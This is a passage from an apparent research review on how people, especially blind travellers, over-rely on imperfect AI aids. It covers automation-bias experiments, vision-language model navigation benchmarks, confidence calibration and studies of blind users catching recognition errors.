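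In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures affected behaviour more than good experiences did. A blind user might therefore give up on a phone after it has sent her to two wrong doors.

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, pooled results from 20 studies of aids that detect or diagnose problems. The benefit fell steadily as reliability fell, and below about 70% reliability people did worse with the aid than without it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75% and notes that people may keep depending on an aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

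The 70% figure comes from tasks that the participants could do reasonably well by themselves, though it is sometimes treated as a minimum standard for any aid. If four bus routes serve a stop and a blind traveller has nobody to ask, a phone that reads the bus number correctly 60% of the time is much better than a one-in-four guess. The threshold for a blind user therefore depends on how well she can do each task without the phone.

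### Following a robot in a staged fire

Of these experiments, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) came closest to real navigation. Each participant followed a robot through a building to a meeting room, then filled in a survey and read a magazine article there, without knowing what the experiment was about. The robot was labelled as an emergency guide, and a hidden researcher steered it. It took an efficient route for half the participants. For the other half, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one (World Economic Forum, *Would you trust a robot to save your life?*, 2016).

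The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, lit in red and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, marked with exit signs. All 26 participants in the analysis followed the robot, including those who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people took part, but two stayed in the room and the researchers excluded two others for unrelated reasons.

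Robinette had expected people to trust the robot too little, but they trusted it too much. The team suggested that people under time pressure may have treated it as an authority.

Following the robot was less clearly a mistake. The back exit existed, and there was smoke in the hallway to the front. A newcomer might reasonably assume that a robot labelled as an emergency guide could find the building's exits, even if it had guided them poorly to a meeting room. Many of the 26 could defend their choice by the results they had reason to expect.

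The follow-up tests give stronger evidence of over-reliance, though they were very small. In some, the robot broke down on the way to the room and an experimenter told the participant so, but most people still followed it in the emergency. In another, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room, partly blocked by furniture, with no visible way out. Two tried to go in, two stood beside the robot until an experimenter fetched them, and two left by the way they had come. The error made by the two who waited would not be included in a count of wrong turns, because they neither followed the robot's directions nor used their own judgment.

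This experiment applies to blind travellers better than screen-based experiments do, because one of the checks that participants neglected did not require sight. They had walked in through the front door minutes earlier and could have gone back from memory. Blind people who travel independently often make a point of remembering the way in, so they might do better than these participants. But someone who has followed a guide through several turns while concentrating on obstacles may not remember the route clearly, and would then have less to check the guide's directions against.

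The participants had also seen the poor guidance themselves, during the same task of finding a way through the same building. If even that did not deter them, a traveller who knows in general that language models make mistakes may not remember it when she is in a hurry. But urgency seems to matter a great deal. In the team's earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes.

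Explanations can increase over-reliance. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated emergency in which a robot directed people one way and a crowd of animated characters went another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it gave an explanation. A blind pedestrian can often hear other people set off at a crossing and use that as evidence, but a phone that explains its advice might lead her to give that evidence less weight.

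### Wrong answers from language models

Doctors can check a language model's advice against their own knowledge, so studying them helps test whether expertise protects against over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each physician worked through six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

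Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases may have been about twice as large. The trial shows that medical knowledge and a course on AI did not fully protect the physicians from wrong advice, even though they were free to reject it. It does not show that they over-relied on the model in general, because no group worked without its advice.

Results from the US military academy at West Point are more favourable to training. Defense One (2026) describes a study in which cadets, who learn about AI as part of their education, were less than half as likely as the general public to trust a mistaken chatbot. They were also more likely to look at the chatbot's confidence indicators. However, West Point selects its students, so their schooling may explain only part of the difference.

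In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. They relied more on the model's answers, both right and wrong, when it explained them. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

A contradiction is one of the few signs of error that a user can detect without sight. For example, a blind user can notice when a phone's spoken directions place the door on her left and then have her reach for it on the right. But she has to remember the first part while hearing the second, whereas the participants could reread the text. Sources are also less useful to her, because no web page shows whether the road outside is clear now. A second photograph from a different angle would be a closer equivalent, but taking one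 requires time.

Blind travellers can have less evidence than the physicians for checking an AI's answer. A physician who has never seen a disease still knows a good deal about the patient's symptoms, but a blind person asking an AI for the number on a bus may have no independent evidence of what it is. Training on AI can't supply that evidence, though it can help them decide when to ask the driver.

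### What made people check, and what it cost

Telling people to check had little effect. Skitka ran a second simulator experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, which made no difference to either kind of error. Training that told students they must verify every instruction did not reliably help either. Having a partner who was also responsible for watching the screen did not reliably help, although the partner had to do multiplication problems at the same time.

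Students who were taught about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, obeyed fewer of the six wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found the reverse pattern in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Their 24 participants ran a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced missed alarms, while the others were only told that these could occur. Experiencing the failures reduced later omission errors but had no effect on commission errors.

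The tasks differed and the second experiment was small, but together the experiments suggest that people learn about the particular failure they have practised with and do not generalise far from it. On a quiet street, an orientation and mobility instructor could have a student ask the phone what is ahead when it is likely to leave out a low obstacle, then find the obstacle with her cane. In a separate exercise, she could follow the phone's wrong directions to a door and find a wall instead. Neither exercise would teach her much about traffic, where an instructor cannot safely let her act on the phone's error. Dzindolet's results also suggest that a student who has just experienced several staged failures may stop using the phone for tasks it does well.

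Holding people accountable for their results had mixed effects. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots held accountable by the researchers performed no better than the others. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, regardless of their group, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. In *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. A blind pedestrian at a kerb already has her own safety at stake, so holding her accountable would probably add little.

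Another proposal is to replace an on-off alarm with a graded one that separates possible hazards from probable ones. In principle, people can then save their checking for doubtful cases. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* left open whether this helps in practice. On a street, a blind traveller would also have to learn to tell the grades apart by sound or vibration while walking.

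*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in pictured meals to cut the carbohydrates. In one design, they made their own choice before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. In another, they had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

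The version that asks the user to decide first would suit a blind pedestrian best. She could listen to the traffic and decide before asking the phone. A forced wait after the camera has taken its picture would be dangerous at a kerb because it would delay the answer further. Deciding first also doesn't help with a tin label or a bus number if she has no basis for a decision. Users disliked the designs that worked best, so they might switch to another app if theirs imposed a pause on every question.

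*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. In difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI highlighted its route, which made its answer easier to check. The highlighting made little difference in easy mazes, where people could find the exit themselves without much trouble. Explanations that were hard to follow were much less helpful. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right.

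The effect of money suggests that people check more when more is at stake, so blind travellers may already check an aid more carefully when crossing a road than when finding a door. But the participants could always have found the error by working through the maze, and a larger reward paid them for that effort. A blind traveller at a noisy kerb may not be able to detect an error, even with extra effort.

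## How often models give blind travellers wrong guidance, and whether their confidence shows it

Whether a traveller relies too much on her phone depends on how often it answers her questions correctly. In the experiments with sighted users, researchers mostly set the aid's error rate in advance. A vision-language model's error rate on a street isn't known in advance, so researchers estimate it with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images or videos with questions and reference answers.

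Several recent benchmarks concern blind people, but a traveller could not use their headline scores as *p* in the calculation. Most of these scores measure how closely a reply matches a reference answer, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60% of the answers were right. Most are also for models that newer ones have replaced.

### Answering questions and giving warnings

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 761 videos, lasting about 47 hours, for *VIABench*. Of these, 530 came from blind and low-vision people who post on video sites, and trained annotators acted out the other 231. The real footage has faults such as a blocked lens, bad exposure or an upside-down image, as one would expect when the person filming cannot see the picture.

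The models had to answer questions about what the camera had shown so far, guide a user step by step towards a goal, and give unprompted warnings and cues of 21 kinds, including stairs, obstacles and drifting off course. A warning counted only if it came within a time window that annotators had marked, and a missed event scored 0. GPT-5 then graded the content of each timely warning from 0 to 1, taking marks off for a wrong location, type of obstacle or instruction.

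| Score out of 100 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi-VL (small, open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 62.9 | 58.8 | 33.3 |
| Step-by-step guidance | 51.7 | 43.5 | 16.2 |
| Unprompted warnings, all kinds | 21.9 | 21.3 | 15.4 |
| Obstacles | 18.9 | 16.6 | 10.8 |
| Drifting off course | 16.0 | 21.0 | 3.0 |
| Pedestrian lights | 8.7 | 28.7 | 10.4 |
| Crosswalks | 6.0 | 4.0 | 41.7 |

GPT-5 had the best overall score, 28.8, and did almost three times as well at answering questions as at giving warnings. These scores suggest that a traveller should not expect a phone that answers her questions well to mention a step she has not asked about, and that relying on it to do so would lead to omission errors.

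Part of the gap comes from the test's design. The models received the video up to that moment when answering questions, but for warnings GPT-5 and Gemini received one frame per second, each on its own. A single frame cannot show that someone is drifting off course. Kimi-VL saw each frame together with the earlier ones, which may help explain its much higher score on crosswalks. The test also included few crosswalks. The detection rates of the open models that Liu's team tested in the same way as Kimi-VL are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests about 41 events. GPT-5's score of 6.0 is therefore weak evidence of how well it recognises crosswalks. GPT-5 also graded its own replies and may have scored them too generously.

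The newest models in this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out in 2025, and developers have released stronger ones since. The scores show which tasks were hardest for the tested models, but the best models of late 2026 may score higher.

A model can also achieve a high detection rate by talking too much, because the rate does not count needless warnings. LiveCC, a model built for live video, produced some output during 75.8% of the events but scored only 3.1 for its warnings, because it narrated the scene almost continuously and much of what it said was irrelevant. On a street, such commentary would mask the sound of traffic, and the user would probably switch it off. The open models that had to choose when to speak all detected fewer than 45% of events. One of the best of them, InternVL3.5-8B, detected 43% and scored 18.5, so even its timely warnings earned less than half the marks for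 content.

The models were also slow. Processing 32 frames of video on one server graphics chip, Qwen2.5-VL-7B took about 4.6 seconds to respond and InternVL3.5 took about 15.5. A person can walk several metres in 4.6 seconds, so a correct warning about a step could arrive after the traveller has reached it.

Training a model on hazards can help it judge risk. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *I Can See Forever!*, filmed 1,204 clips of places such as bus stops, pavements and banks, and sorted them into four levels of risk. VITA-1.5, an open model for live video, chose the right level 26% of the time, about what guessing would achieve if the levels were equally common. After further training on such clips, it reached 62%. More than a third of its judgements were still wrong, and confusing "no risk" with "high risk" counts the same in this score as confusing two neighbouring levels.

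### Left, right and distance

Directions are a common source of error. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance*, photographed two chairs at different distances and mirrored some of the pictures. They asked models which chair was closer, repeating the question 100 times for each picture. In one mirrored pair, GPT-4V was right 97% of the time when the closer chair was on the left and 61% when it was on the right. In another, the figures were 81% and 13%. The chairs and distances were the same in each pair, so the model's answers were partly biased towards the left.

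GPT-4o was right at least 99% of the time on all the chair pictures in this study, which tested models from 2023 and 2024. But it can still confuse left and right in a live room. Zhang and colleagues recorded a case in which a tester asked where the cane was and GPT-4o placed it on the right, near a black chair, when it was on the left. A blind person following this answer would waste some time searching the wrong side of the room, but would eventually learn that the phone was wrong.

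Zhang and colleagues also recorded a more dangerous error. A tester told Zhipu, a Chinese assistant, that she had reached the bottom of the stairs and asked what was in front of her. It replied that she was at the top, with a hallway ahead, and didn't mention the stairs. She could notice that this contradicted what she had just said. If she had not known where she was, only her cane could have revealed the stairs.

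These errors came from tests with fairly high success rates. Three blindfolded people used the assistants for tasks such as finding objects, climbing stairs and boarding vehicles. With GPT-4o, they succeeded in about 93% of tasks in English and 94% in Chinese, but in only 50% of transport tasks in English. Each task took about three prompts on average, so a success could include an early wrong answer that the tester recovered from.

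Tests with blindfolded people may also overstate how well an assistant works for blind people. In a separate trial of Zhipu, three blindfolded people completed all their tasks, while five blind or severely visually impaired people completed 79% on average. The groups were very small, and one of the blind participants was 90. But people who normally see may find it easier to use descriptions written for sighted people.

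Models also struggle with position in more complicated scenes. *mmWalk* (2025) recorded 120 walks in a driving simulator and used GPT-4o and the simulator's record of object positions to write 69,391 questions and answers. It tested six open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Without extra training, the highest average score was 41.35 out of 100, or 43.71 when the prompt included three example answers. On questions about spatial relations, no model scored above 24.71, which is an average grade of just under 2 on the underlying scale of 1 to 5. Some of the same models scored above 80 on questions about the weather and what the walker was doing.

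Further training on the simulated walks raised one model's score for assessing risks from 14.92 to 53.71, but its score for spatial relations rose only from 17.03 to 28.05. A developer could produce an aid that is much better at recognising that a hazard exists but still poor at telling the user where it is. Even a vague warning is of some use to a person with a cane, because she can slow down and search. But a wrong position may be worse than none if she trusts it and steps towards the hazard.

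### Guidance that sounds right

In *VLAN*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adapt a route to the person taking it. They turned videos of real scenes into editable 3D environments and added obstacles. A low barrier that a humanoid robot can get round may be high-risk for a blind person and impassable for a wheelchair user. Guidance for a blind user had to give distances in steps and directions as clock positions, warn of the risk, avoid relying on sight, and take account of any blocked route. A reply succeeded only if it met every requirement.

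The best of seven open models, Qwen3-VL-8B, succeeded on 43.6% of 1,931 routes, and the worst on 11.8%. Some failures would do little harm, such as giving a distance in metres, so a blind person may be able to safely follow more than 43.6% of the routes. The models had only 3 to 11 billion parameters, and the test did not include the leading commercial models.

Hu's team also scored how closely each reply resembled the ideal instruction. Molmo2-8B scored highest for blind users, at 0.781 out of 1, but succeeded on only 13.1% of routes. A traveller cannot judge guidance by how competent it sounds, partly because a reply can closely resemble a good one while an essential detail is wrong or missing.

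A correct description does not guarantee a correct route either. Hu and colleagues tested models that had to steer a robot or drone, comparing whether each model named the type of obstacle correctly with whether its planned movements succeeded. Qwen3-VL-8B named the obstacle correctly in about 45% of cases, but its movements failed in more than a third of those. In another 33% of all cases, it named the obstacle wrongly but still reached the goal. These were robot tasks, but the results are relevant to what a blind traveller can check without sight. If a phone app identifies a bin ahead and directs her to pass it on the left, she can confirm with her cane that the bin is there, but that does not tell her whether the left side is clear.

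Results in edited scenes may also be too favourable. When Qwen3-VL-8B gave spoken-style guidance to humanoid robots, blind people and wheelchair users, its average success rate was 30.6% in edited scenes and 20.0% on 30 routes filmed in real places, though 30 routes are too few to measure the drop precisely.

Li's team asked models to guide someone to an empty chair and had two students judge the replies. GPT-4o gave a good route in 92% of replies and dealt correctly with obstacles in 84%. The figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro were 13% and 64%. Both models are old, but the difference between them shows that AI guidance has no single error rate. Changing the model behind an app may greatly change the app's reliability, and users who had learned how far to trust it would have to relearn this.

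### Answers without enough evidence

In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025), Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen and his colleagues tested 12 openly available models (13, by Hildebrandt's count in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (2026)). They used questionnaire replies from 106 people to choose five sets of tasks, including describing photographs, answering questions about them and reading Braille. In some tasks, the models should have declined to answer because the image or video did not contain enough information for a reliable answer. The models often answered anyway, without signalling any uncertainty.

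Søgaard told Hildebrandt that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". If he is right, a listener who treats a confident tone as a sign of accuracy will be misled most when she most needs help. But he was summarising how the replies read, not measuring their stated confidence against their accuracy, and the study did not test live navigation.

Models can accept a false assumption in a user's question. In one of the *VIABench* videos, a user standing on a fixed staircase asks why the escalator is not moving and whether there is a power cut. Two open models suggested that the escalator was out of service, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the user was on stairs, with escalators to either side. A sighted person would rarely ask such a question, so a model tested only on sighted people's questions could do well even if it failed to correct this kind of mistake.

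In another video, a user asked how much time was left on a washing machine. GPT-5 replied that the display was not readable from that angle and explained how to move the camera. Gemini replied that 25 minutes remained. Liu and colleagues present both as suitable responses to a blind user, but their reference answer was to move the camera closer. If the display was unreadable, Gemini's answer was a guess, and nothing in its wording showed that. The user could check by waiting for the machine to finish, which would be too late to help with her plans but would teach her something about how reliable the phone's answers are.

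Descriptions can reassure people before anyone has checked that they are right. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, asked six blind and low-vision people to rate replies to requests for guidance. The participants found that the replies reduced their fear and gave them something to act on. They wanted concrete directions and distances, and disliked general warnings to watch out for cars. The researchers then had 25 sighted people judge whether directions and distances matched the picture, whether the replies identified hazards, and whether they invented anything. Kim and colleagues used these ratings to test an automatic judge they had built, so their main results concern how well that judge agrees with people and do not settle whether the models are ready to guide blind and low-vision people.

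### Measuring a model's confidence

If wrong answers came with low confidence, an app could use it to warn the user. The usual measure of how well confidence matches accuracy is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

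ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i* and *N* is the total. A score of zero means confidence matches accuracy in every group.

Li and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to count the chairs in eight pictures, 100 times each, with a setting that allowed its answers to vary. The model gave the same number every time for each picture, but it was wrong on two of the eight, counting two chairs where there were three and four where there were five. If confidence is measured by the share of repeated answers that agree, the model was 100% confident throughout and right 75% of the time, which gives an expected calibration error of 0.25.

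Eight pictures of chairs can't establish how well calibrated a model is in general, and this one is from 2024. But the result does show that a blind user who asks the same phone about the same photograph twice and gets the same answer may be no closer to knowing whether it is right. GPT-4V's answers varied more, and this variation was sometimes a useful warning, as when its answers were split between two and three chairs. Yet it miscounted one picture of four chairs 97 times out of 100. A new photograph from another position would give the model different evidence, though it could still repeat the same mistake.

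### Spoken confidence and internal probability

When a vision-language model generates a reply, it computes probabilities for the wording. "The road is clear" and "no cars are coming" make nearly the same claim, and the model may split its probability between them, so a low probability for one sentence does not necessarily mean that the evidence about the road is weak.

A model's reply can sound confident without strong evidence. Models learn their tone from human writing and from further training that rewards replies people like. If people prefer confident replies, a model can learn to produce them for blurred pictures as well as sharp ones. Asking the model how sure it is does not solve the problem, because it generates "95%" in the same way as the rest of its reply and does not necessarily base the figure on an internal measurement. The speech synthesiser reads out guesses and well-supported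 answers in the same voice.

Developers can sometimes read an internal probability directly. For their open models, Liu and colleagues posed a forced choice between A, warn the user, and B, do not. After each frame they took the raw scores *z* that the model gave to the two letters and converted them into a probability:

P(warn) = *e*^*z*ᴬ / (*e*^*z*ᴬ + *e*^*z*ᴮ)

An app could use P(warn) to decide when to speak, instead of depending on the model's choice of words. Outsiders cannot apply the method to GPT-5 or Gemini, because they cannot alter how those models produce their output. The open models still missed more than half of the events when P(warn) decided whether they spoke. Before anyone can read a P(warn) of 0.9 as a nine-in-ten chance that a warning is needed, someone has to compare the figure with what was really in the street, and repeat the comparison when the model, the camera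 or the kind of street changes.

### Answering only when confidence is high

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence reaches a threshold *t*, and otherwise abstaining. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage = P(confidence ≥ *t*)

selective error = P(wrong | confidence ≥ *t*)

Raising the threshold lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. It lowers the error only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

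Suppose a phone reads 100 bus numbers and gets 20 wrong. It assigns high confidence to 60 readings, 3 of them wrong, and low confidence to the other 40, 17 of them wrong. If it reads out every number, its error rate is 20%. If it reads out only the 60 high-confidence numbers, its error rate falls to 5%, and its coverage, the share of numbers it reads out, falls to 60%.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the traveller can do when the app gives no reading. If she can ask the driver, she loses little. At the earlier stop with four routes and nobody to ask, she is worse off, because 23 of the 40 withheld readings were right, whereas a guess would be right one time in four. An app that abstains can therefore cause under-reliance. GPT-5's reply about the washing machine shows a less harmful way to abstain, because it included advice on taking a better picture.

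If the phone attached 80% confidence to all 100 readings, its expected calibration error would be zero, but a confidence threshold could only keep or discard them all. Claude's chair counts have the same problem and are also poorly calibrated. Its two wrong counts were as consistent as its six right ones, so no threshold on consistency would separate them.

### Why good average calibration can miss half the hazards

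Suppose a model examines 1,000 frames from a walk, 20 of which contain a hazard. It detects 10 of the hazards, misses the other 10, and raises no false alarms.

| | Model reports a hazard | Model reports "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 10 | 10 |
| No hazard | 0 | 980 |

The model is right about 990 of 1,000 frames, so it is 99% accurate. It labels 990 frames "clear" and is right about 980 of them, also 99%. If it gives 99% confidence to every "clear" and 100% to every warning, its expected calibration error is almost zero, even though it misses 10 of the 20 hazards.

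The high figures come mostly from the empty frames, as they did for the earlier software that always answered "clear". When this model reports "clear", the chance of a hazard falls from 2% to about 1%. But in the earlier kerb example, where stepping in front of a car counts as a loss of 1,000, following this "clear" has an expected loss of about 10, compared with 8 for crossing by ear. A traveller who steps out on hearing "99% certain" is therefore choosing the worse option, even though the figure is accurate.

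The same model would also be badly calibrated on a busier street, even if it detected hazards just as well. If 200 of the 1,000 frames contained hazards and it still missed half, it would report "clear" 900 times and be right 800 times, or 89%. A stated confidence of 99% would then be ten percentage points too high. Developers who calibrate an aid on quiet pavements cannot assume that its confidence figures will be accurate at a junction.

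Abstention helps here only if the model can distinguish the missed hazards from pavement that really is clear. Suppose all ten are among 100 dim frames that the model called clear, and its confidence is lower for those frames. An app that declined to answer for them would give no false "clear" and still cover 90% of the walk, leaving the traveller to use her cane and hearing for the rest. But if the model cannot distinguish the missed hazards from empty pavement, declining to answer for a random 100 of the "clear" frames would remove only about one of the ten.

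Counting frames can also be a misleading measure of the danger to a person. At one frame per second, 1,000 frames cover about 17 minutes, and the 20 hazard frames might show only four obstacles for five seconds each. A model that misses half of those hazard frames might detect every obstacle a little late, or might miss two of them completely. Liu and colleagues' time windows are a better measure because one timely warning counts as detecting the whole event. The useful figures for a traveller are how many hazards of each kind the aid misses completely and how much time its warnings leave her to stop.

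Confidence scores are least useful when a model leaves something out. In the earlier example of the café, the bench and the unmentioned scooter, the phone's confidence scores could rightly have been high for everything it described. It made no claim about the scooter, so there was no score to lower or answer to withhold.

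## Experiments on whether blind users detect AI errors

If an aid's wrong answers sound like its right ones, users have to catch the errors themselves. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured how often they do. Twelve blind and low-vision people, aged 32 to 70, used a phone app called URCam at home with 15 grocery products that the researchers had trained it to recognise. Three were totally blind, five had some light perception, and four were legally blind, which can leave some usable sight.

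Each participant picked up a product, photographed it and heard URCam's label for it. They then told the researchers whether they thought the label was right and how sure they were. After all 15 products, they repeated the task in a different order. Only 76% of URCam's labels were right, and the researchers did not plant any of the errors.

URCam's technology is old. Hong (2021) already described a test with the same 15 products in *Exploring Blind and Sighted Users' Interactions with Error-Prone Speech and Image Recognition*. Its accuracy is still roughly in line with that of newer models on poor photographs. In *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), the best vision-language model correctly identified 75% of products from low-quality pictures, and 69% when a picture had several faults.

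URCam also announced "Don't know" when its confidence was below 0.4 or too evenly spread across the products, and the participant then took more photographs until she got a label. This happened in about 8 of each person's 30 trials. Participants usually responded sensibly, by turning the product to show the camera another side. Even so, about a quarter of the labels the app did give were wrong.

### What the participants caught

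On average, participants caught 49% of the wrong labels. They caught 51% on the first attempt and 46% on the second, a difference that could be due to chance. On the second attempt they decided faster, in 4.2 seconds instead of 6.75, and felt less certain. Some had noticed that the app gave the same product a different label from before, which made them doubt the app more but didn't help them find the errors. Hong and Kacorri don't mention telling participants which labels had been wrong, and without that feedback participants could not learn much from practice.

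Participants' certainty was a poor indicator of when they should recheck a label. They were certain or very certain in 90% of trials when they accepted a correct label and in 84% when they accepted an incorrect one. Rechecking only the accepted labels they felt unsure about would therefore leave 84% of the accepted errors in place. Yet eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were difficult to identify, while three strongly agreed.

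The errors participants caught were often ones that touch could reveal. One participant could tell that the app had confused chicken broth with diced tomatoes because broth moves more like a liquid in the can. Touch does not help distinguish Coca-Cola from Diet Coke. The products also included two coffees, two dried herbs and three bags of crisps, so many wrong labels named something that felt much like the right product. Another participant used logic to catch an error when the app labelled two cans of sparkling water as apricot. She knew that one had to be mango, but only because the researchers had told her what was on the table.

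Before the task, the researchers asked participants about the camera apps they used at home. In nine of the 20 pairings of a participant with an app, the participant never verified the app's output. One explained, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it". Participants cared most about errors in reading banknotes, expiry dates and other important numbers, which are also hard to check by touch. In six pairings, participants reported never having encountered an error, but they may have missed some.

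### Separating poor evidence from too much trust

A participant may miss a wrong label because she cannot tell that it is wrong, or because she rejects labels only when she has strong doubts. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. In this theory, every label causes her some suspicion, depending on how the product feels and what she remembers, and she rejects a label when her suspicion passes a cut-off. Wrong labels cause more suspicion on average, but some right labels seem more suspicious than some wrong ones.

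Her sensitivity, *d′*, is the difference between her average suspicion of wrong labels and her average suspicion of right ones. It is measured in standard deviations, which describe how much her suspicion varies from label to label. If *d′* is zero, she cannot tell wrong labels from right ones. Her criterion, *c*, is how far the cut-off lies above or below the midpoint between the two averages. A positive *c* means she leans towards accepting labels.

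Both can be worked out from *H*, the share of wrong labels she rejects, and *F*, the share of right labels she rejects:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Participants rejected 49% of wrong labels and just under 4% of right ones, which gives *z* values of about −0.03 and −1.79. Their sensitivity was therefore about 1.8, which means they could distinguish right labels from wrong ones fairly well. Their criterion was about 0.9, which means they leaned towards accepting labels.

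Leaning towards accepting is reasonable when most labels are right. The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs:

best *c* = ln[(P(right) / P(wrong)) × (cost of a needless recheck / cost of a missed error)] / *d′*

If a missed error and a needless recheck are equally bad, this is ln(0.76 / 0.24) / 1.77, or about 0.65. If a missed error is ten times as bad, it falls to about −0.65. The table sets the harm of a needless recheck at 1.

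| Criterion | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels rejected | Cost per 100 labels, equal costs | Cost per 100 labels, missed error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the participants) | 49% | 4% | 15 | 125 |
| 0.65 | 59% | 6% | 15 | 103 |
| −0.65 | 94% | 41% | 33 | 46 |

If accepting a wrong label and rejecting a correct one are equally bad, the participants did almost as well as anyone with their sensitivity to errors could, so missing half the errors was hardly a mistake. If the product were a medicine or something that might contain an allergen, missing an error would be worse, and the same behaviour would do nearly three times as much harm as necessary, which would be over-reliance. The experiment does not show whether the participants over-relied on the app, because nothing happened to those who accepted a wrong label, and the researchers did not test how well participants could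 identify the products without the app.

The formula also implies that a user of a very accurate app can miss nine errors in ten and still be relying on it correctly, provided the errors do little harm. Readers of these studies could easily mistake these misses for over-reliance. Suppose the app improved until 98% of its labels were right, while the costs stayed equal and the user's sensitivity did not change. Her best criterion would rise to about 2.2, and she would catch only about 9% of the errors.

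This is a rough calculation from group averages. It treats 12 people as one, although the share of errors they caught varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. It also assumes that suspicion follows two bell curves of the same width, which is doubtful here. Perhaps half of the wrong labels were obvious by touch and the other half gave no clue. That would also produce a rejection rate of about 50% for wrong labels and almost zero for right ones, but participants could not then reach 94% just by being more suspicious in general. They would have to recheck every item that feels the same as something else, such as cola, coffee and bags of crisps, which is probably more practical advice for users anyway.

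### Listening for errors when neither group can look

The grocery experiment had no sighted group. Hong compared 12 blind and 12 sighted people on a different task, dictating short messages to a phone with a blank screen. A synthetic voice read back the words the phone had recognised, and participants pointed out the mistakes they noticed. Blind participants identified 42% of the errors and sighted participants 38%.

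In *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio*, the journal version of the study, Hong, Vaing and colleagues thought blind people might catch more errors because screen-reader users are used to synthetic speech. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but groups of 12 are too small to rule one out. The results are compatible with blind participants catching anywhere from about 8 percentage points fewer errors to about 16 more. They show no sign that blindness itself makes people more credulous when everyone has to rely on hearing.

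Participants in this task had better evidence than someone listening to an AI description, because they had composed the message a few seconds earlier and knew what the voice should have read out. Some errors, such as a missing apostrophe, were inaudible, but participants identified only 45% of the errors that did sound different from the original. In more than 96% of trials, they were certain or very certain that they had found every error. The phone got only about 4% of words wrong, and Hong suggested that this reliability may have made participants less vigilant, as it did for Parasuraman's sighted operators.

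Errors seem harder to detect in longer messages. In three further trials, participants dictated messages averaging 53 words instead of 23, and identified only 25% of the errors. The longer messages also contained more errors per word, so length may not be the only cause. An AI description of a street can easily run to 50 words, and a listener who is also walking has less attention for it.

People checking dictated text by ear miss added words far more often than omitted ones. Nowrin and Vertanen (2024), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, had 48 sighted people check dictated sentences by ear. They located 49% of the errors overall, including 62% of missing words but only 2% of words the software had added. Hong found a smaller gap, with 59% of missing words and 18% of added words located. In a scene description, an added detail is an invented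 object, and these results suggest that listeners will rarely question it. The higher detection rate for missing words probably does not carry over to scene descriptions, because speakers can notice a gap in their own sentence, while a blind traveller has no original to compare with a description that leaves out a scooter.

### Checking more without catching more

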